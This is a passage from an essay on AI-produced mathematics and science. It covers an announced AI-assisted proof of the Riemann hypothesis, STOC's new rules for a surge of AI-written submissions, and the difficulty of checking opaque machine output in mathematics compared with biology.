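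Nguyen's prediction has held up fairly well so far. By 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also made a more readable edition, which is four times as long, at 300,000 lines. As the king in Lem's story discovered, something short is not necessarily easy. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and says that nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate about sums over primes. Rubinstein's own 265-page account still reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

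Some machine-assisted proofs were understandable from the start. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster had also released a proof about fluids under an outside force, with significant AI input. Tao says Buckmaster explained some of its key ideas over the telephone. The proof repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, and the larger movements amplify each set of ripples until it dominates, just in time for the next set to be added. Buckmaster could explain this because he had worked on the proof himself. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had worked largely alone, and Alpöge (2026) writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end of the Riemann proof. He intends to do his best to understand it.

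### A glut of theorems?

Lem feared that an information farm that outpaced its owners would flood them with true but useless results. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, seem to face a similar problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone would want a solution. The 2025 and 2026 conferences received about 800 submissions each. For 2027 the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC now lists 1,665.

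The committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for a committee of that size in an ordinary year. The new rules limit authors to five papers each and require them to put their names on their work and make it public. They must also submit a video explaining the result, 20 to 30 minutes long according to STOC's call for papers. The committee judges only the paper, but a suspicious reader can use the video to see whether the authors understand what they have proved, a test the conference had never needed before.

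Many of the papers may be good. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI is increasingly often as good as papers at major conferences. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. As Lem predicted, sorting such results by importance takes time even if a computer has already checked every one.

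Yet this differs from the glut Lem described. His mindless farm produces a way to dye Jupiter's clouds golden, whereas people had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Mathematicians had written down most of the famous questions, argued about which ones mattered, and in some cases offered a million dollars for the answer. The proofs also use terms that specialists know. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on large parts of existing number theory, so its readers are better placed than Lem's medieval scholars, who could not use the radio astronomy they had. Readers can also use the same tools as authors. STOC allows its reviewers to use language models, and a model helped to shorten the Riemann proof.

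The mathematicians' main complaint is that the answers they wanted most arrived too soon and without the ideas that were supposed to come with them. Lem worried instead about answers to questions that nobody had asked. His remedy was for people to choose the farm's tasks, which would not have helped here because people did choose them.

STOC's problem is closer to Lem's, because the number of papers has grown faster than the number of people able to judge them. But 1,665 papers are far fewer than a billion inventions, and a limit on submissions is a fairly ordinary solution.

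### Where nobody can check

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Eamon Duede argued that opacity is a problem mainly when people treat a network's output as a claim that needs justification, or base important decisions on it. If they treat the output as a suggestion and justify it in some other way, how the network produced it hardly matters. Mathematicians could likewise prove Ramanujan's formulas without understanding the dreams in which he said they came to him.

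*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* extends this to proofs that nobody can read through, arguing that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque machine's proofs if a transparent checker is attached to the machine. The Riemann hypothesis is now an example. Duede's later essay with De Toffoli is consistent with this argument, since someone can know that a theorem is true and still want to know why.

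The argument is convincing in mathematics, where many results, like Cole's factors, are much easier to check than to find. Rubinstein's fullest check of the shortened Riemann proof took five hours. Checking AlphaEvolve's spheres and multiplication rules takes far less time.

Biology is harder. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses from KOSMOS about radiation and cells. KOSMOS is an AI system that reads papers, analyses data and reports its findings. One hypothesis held up, one was plausible but uncertain, and one failed. The failed hypothesis was that a group of DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation, but randomly chosen genes predicted it just as well. All three had sounded reasonable, and according to the paper, fluent writing can be mistaken for careful reasoning without such tests.

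Those tests used existing data. Finding out whether KIRA6 helps people with leukaemia will require giving it to patients and waiting, and most compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments. Co-Scientist can run thousands of debates in the meantime, but they provide no new information about the patients. The COVID-19 programs were easier to test because hospitals had already counted the admissions, but nobody can test them on the next pandemic until it happens.
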